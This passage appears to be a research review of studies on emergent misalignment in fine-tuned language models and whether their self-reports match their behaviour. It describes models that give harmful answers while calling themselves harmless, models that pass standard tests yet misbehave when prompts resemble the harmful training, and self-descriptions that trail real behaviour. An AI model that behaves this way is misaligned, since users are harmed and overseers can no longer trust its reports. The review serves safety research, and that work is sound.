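The smaller models are evidence against a single state. Realignment barely reduced the nano trivia model's harmfulness, but the model's self-rating fell by 0.46. The mini code model became less harmful, and its self-rating rose slightly. Among the six realigned models, the rank correlation is only about 0.4, which could easily arise by chance with so few models.

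The trivia models may have called themselves harmful simply because they had learned to give wrong answers. For a model that developers trained to be harmless, "harmful" is the wrong answer to a question about itself. Training on right answers would then bring back "harmless" even if the harmful behavior remained, as happened in the two smaller trivia models. This explanation doesn't apply to the code models, and among those, only the full-size model's self-rating followed its behavior.

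Part of the mismatch may also come from the measurements. The harm score reflects a model's worst answer in ten, while the self-rating is an average. A realigned model that usually behaves well but occasionally gives a terrible answer could score high for harm and still describe its usual behavior correctly.

A model can also behave well on ordinary prompts and badly on others. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard tests for emergent misalignment but still gave harmful answers when the prompt resembled the code training, for example by asking for the reply as a Python string. If such a model called itself harmless, its report would be accurate only for ordinary prompts. So effects of the harmful training may remain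 even when the model's self-rating and its behavior on ordinary prompts both return to normal.

### Harmful models that call themselves harmless

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (April 2026), Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko tested whether the match between a model's harmful behavior and its self-reports depends on the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets with the same training settings. Each model then read descriptions of two AI systems, one well-behaved and one harmful, and was asked which it resembled more. They also showed each model its own answer to a question beside an answer of the opposite kind, and asked which it would be more likely to give. They repeated both tests with Llama 3.1 70B.

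| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries (Qwen) | Chose the harmful description (Qwen / Llama) | Picked its own answer when that answer was harmful (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% / 95% | 99% / 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% / 81% | 93% / 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% / 76% | 88% / 67% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% / 1% | 14% / 25% |
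| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% / 10% | low / 30% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% / 14% | low / 41% |

The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice behaved harmfully and identified with the harmful system. Behavior and self-report agreed most closely in the financial-advice model, because the other two models' numerical self-ratings understated how harmful they were. The models trained on code, security and legal data also gave many harmful answers but identified with the well-behaved system. Weckauff and colleagues call the first group "coherent" personas and the second "inverted" personas.

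"Inverted" is a little too strong. On the scale from aligned (0) to misaligned (1), the Qwen models in that group rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Their self-ratings had moved in the right direction but stayed below the midpoint. A choice between two descriptions can fail to reveal a shift of this size, and partial sharing, as in the toy model, would produce such a shift.

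The test with the model's own answers shows which kind of answer each model identifies with, but not whether it recognizes its own writing. The alternative answer was always of the opposite kind, so a model that simply preferred harmless text would pick its own harmless answers and reject its own harmful ones, as the second group did.

The wording of the question probably matters too. Bozoukov and colleagues asked a model trained on insecure code whether the code it writes is secure, and it usually answered correctly. The descriptions in the newer study covered topics such as stereotypes and dangerous advice. A model could correctly report that it writes insecure code and still not classify itself as an AI system that dismisses gender equality, even if it sometimes does.

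Weckauff and colleagues also looked for one direction in Qwen's activations that separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and another that separated self-ratings as misaligned from self-ratings as aligned. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every model. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that this explains why some models' reports don't match their behavior, but the directions were also nearly perpendicular in the models whose reports did match. The directions also came from very different texts, full answers and short ratings, so they could differ even if one earlier variable influenced both the answers and the ratings.

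The harm direction in the medical model had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.72 with those in the security and legal models, but only the medical model ever identified with the harmful system. Models with similar internal signs of harmfulness can therefore describe themselves in opposite ways. This suggests that self-description also depends on something else, but it doesn't rule out a shared variable, because nobody changed these directions to test their effect.

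In another experiment, fine-tuning a model on 600 examples in which it claimed to be conscious, *before* training it on harmful advice, made it rate itself as more misaligned but hardly changed how often it gave harmful answers. The same fine-tuning *after* the harmful training lowered both its self-rated misalignment and its rate of harmful answers. Data in which the model denied being conscious reduced harmful answers about as much, so the claims of consciousness probably didn't cause that reduction.

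### A harmful character, or no stable character?

Weckauff and colleagues suggest why some models' reports match their behavior. A model's original training exposes it to many characters, and harmful fine-tuning may strengthen a malicious one. When someone then asks the model whether it is harmful, it answers as that character would. The character would be a variable shared by the behavior and the report, and the model could answer correctly without examining itself.

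Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, found less sign of a stable character. They asked models with emergent misalignment "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most of these models often named the wrong developer or none, and they produced up to dozens of distinct answers, while the original models produced one or two. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception and answered correctly unless the prompt asked for a Python string.

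Their attempts to reverse the harmful behavior suggest another reading of the realignment results. One GPT-4.1 model had become harmful after training on unpopular tastes in art, with an average misalignment score of 0.49. Further training on correct medical advice, correct financial advice, general knowledge or recognizing its own summaries lowered the score to between 0.05 and 0.08, though none of this data concerned art. The new training may have restored the ordinary assistant character, which behaves well and describes itself as well-behaved. Behavior and self-rating would then return to normal together because both depend on which character the model is playing, and the model would not need a variable that measures how harmful it is.

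### A rule the model follows but doesn't list

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (September 2026), Agarwal taught Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. This rule is narrower than harmfulness, a broad trait that many texts describe. To make the training data, Agarwal had the model write recipes for 900 dishes and automatically replaced the five ingredients, for example butter with olive oil. The rule never appeared in the training prompts. A second version of the model learned by trial and error, with a reward for recipes that contained fewer of the five ingredients.

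Agarwal then tested the models on 100 new dishes:

| Measure | Before training | Trained on recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out all five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Includes at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Banned ingredients listed as avoided, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

For the last measure, the model had to list what it would use, then anything else a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. The trained models had a real rule to report but almost never reported it. Their lower scores are not quite a loss of self-knowledge, because the original model had no such rule and was usually wrong when it listed butter as something it would avoid.

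The middle row suggests a reason for this failure, since the models stopped mentioning these ingredients even when the question was about someone else's cooking. Agarwal infers that they had learned to suppress certain words rather than to follow a rule about their own recipes. A model that can't easily write "garlic" would have trouble saying that it avoids garlic. The failure therefore doesn't show that behavior and report have separate causes, because a single variable that suppresses the word would produce the behavior and prevent the report.

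Adding 20 examples of correct self-description to the training data left the score for listing the ingredients at 0.16, but the model became more likely to name at least one when told in the question that it had been trained to avoid some.

To test whether the information was present internally, Agarwal trained a probe to predict which of the five ingredients would be missing from each recipe, using only the model's activations before it began to write. The best probe was right 83.8 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. The whole gain came from soy sauce and sugar, which some dishes need and others don't, so the probe may have recognized the kind of dish. A Scandinavian salmon recipe, for example, wouldn't contain soy sauce under any rule.

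The labels also cast doubt on the probe, because garlic was missing from only 19 percent of the recipes used for it. A model that leaves out all five ingredients about 90 percent of the time would leave out garlic at least that often. The recipes seem to come from a model that wasn't following the rule, and if so, the probe can't show how the rule is stored.

This also weakens the paper's finding that the model's own statements, at 87.8 percent, predicted the missing ingredients better than the probe did. The model made those statements when asked what it would personally use in a dish. Agarwal measured compliance with almost the same question, so the answers are closer to a sample of the behavior than to a report about it.

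*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports a similar failure. After training meant to remove certain knowledge, the models it tested rarely recognized that the knowledge was gone. Some seemed to admit ignorance on multiple-choice questions, but mostly because they favored option E, whatever it contained.

### Training the self-report instead

If one variable drives both behavior and self-report, training the report alone should also change the behavior. Tagade and colleagues had a harmful GPT-4.1 model answer questions about itself, then trained the original GPT-4.1 on those answers. The newly trained model became slightly more harmful than the model that gave the answers. Training on the original model's self-descriptions had no similar effect.

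This looks like strong support for a shared variable, but subliminal learning could also explain it. In subliminal learning, a model can pick up traits from text written by a closely related model even when the text doesn't mention those traits. The self-descriptions might have passed on the harmful behavior this way, and text on another subject might have done the same.

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on accurate records of their own behavior. They first measured how the models answered yes-or-no questions about many topics. They then showed each model several questions of one kind and trained it to state how many out of 100 it would answer with "yes". They scored each model's *acquiescence gap* to isolate what was specific to that model. The gap is how much more often the model endorses a behavior when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". They tested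 the models on 40 kinds of question that were not in the training data.

The training made predictions more accurate, but it also changed the behavior that the models were predicting. The table compares each trained model's predictions with its new behavior and with its old behavior, which the training records described:

| Model | Correlation with new behavior | Correlation with old behavior | Average change in behavior |
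|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama, whose behavior changed most, partly describes the model it "used to be". But according to the labels in their table, this is true of Qwen, while Llama's predictions fit its new behavior better. If the labels are right, Llama's report and behavior may have changed together, even though the training data described only the old behavior. If Llama's two figures are swapped, its report was out of date. Either way, at least one model's self-report fit its old behavior better than its new behavior.

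The change in behavior isn't good evidence for a shared variable, since almost any fine-tuning changes behavior somewhat. The models also learned a narrow skill. In a separate experiment, training Llama to predict its answers to single prompts raised its accuracy from 46 to 74 percent, but its descriptions of how it tends to behave across situations hardly improved. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes its answer to a single prompt while reading the prompt, whereas a tendency across situations may exist only in the weights and not as any single activation. If so, many dispositions would have no shared variable that a report could be based on.

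### Broad traits and narrow rules

Reports may follow behavior when training changes a concept the model already has, and fail when it teaches a narrow rule. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis about the gambling model would predict this pattern. "Harmful" and "risk-seeking" are common ideas that a model can already put into words, while few texts describe someone who avoids exactly those five ingredients. The full-size GPT-4.1 models fit the pattern, and so do the ingredient rule and the trigger-dependent behavior that Gemma learned but couldn't report.

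There are exceptions in both directions. The models trained on legal and security advice became broadly harmful and still identified with the well-behaved system. GPT-4o could partly report five random weights for a character choosing condos, even though those preferences were narrow and arbitrary. Harmfulness may not be one concept either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned behavior can misbehave in quite different ways.

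The four main studies also differ in too many ways for us to isolate the effect of breadth. The ingredient model was small, and smaller models did worse in the realignment study too. The questions about harm required only a rating or a choice, whereas the ingredient question required a list of specific items. Blandfort and Pawar trained the reports and didn't try to change the behavior.

Only the study of six harmful datasets varied the kind of behavior while keeping the model and training settings the same. All six datasets produced broad harm, so breadth alone doesn't explain the difference between the study's two groups. The financial, sports and medical datasets all came from one earlier paper and the other three didn't, so the way the examples were written may matter as much as their subject.

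Timing could also explain some of the failures. In the experiment by Atkinson and colleagues, Qwen's reports became accurate long after its choices did. The studies of realignment and ingredients compared models only before and after training, so they don't show whether the reports would have caught up with the new behavior after more training.
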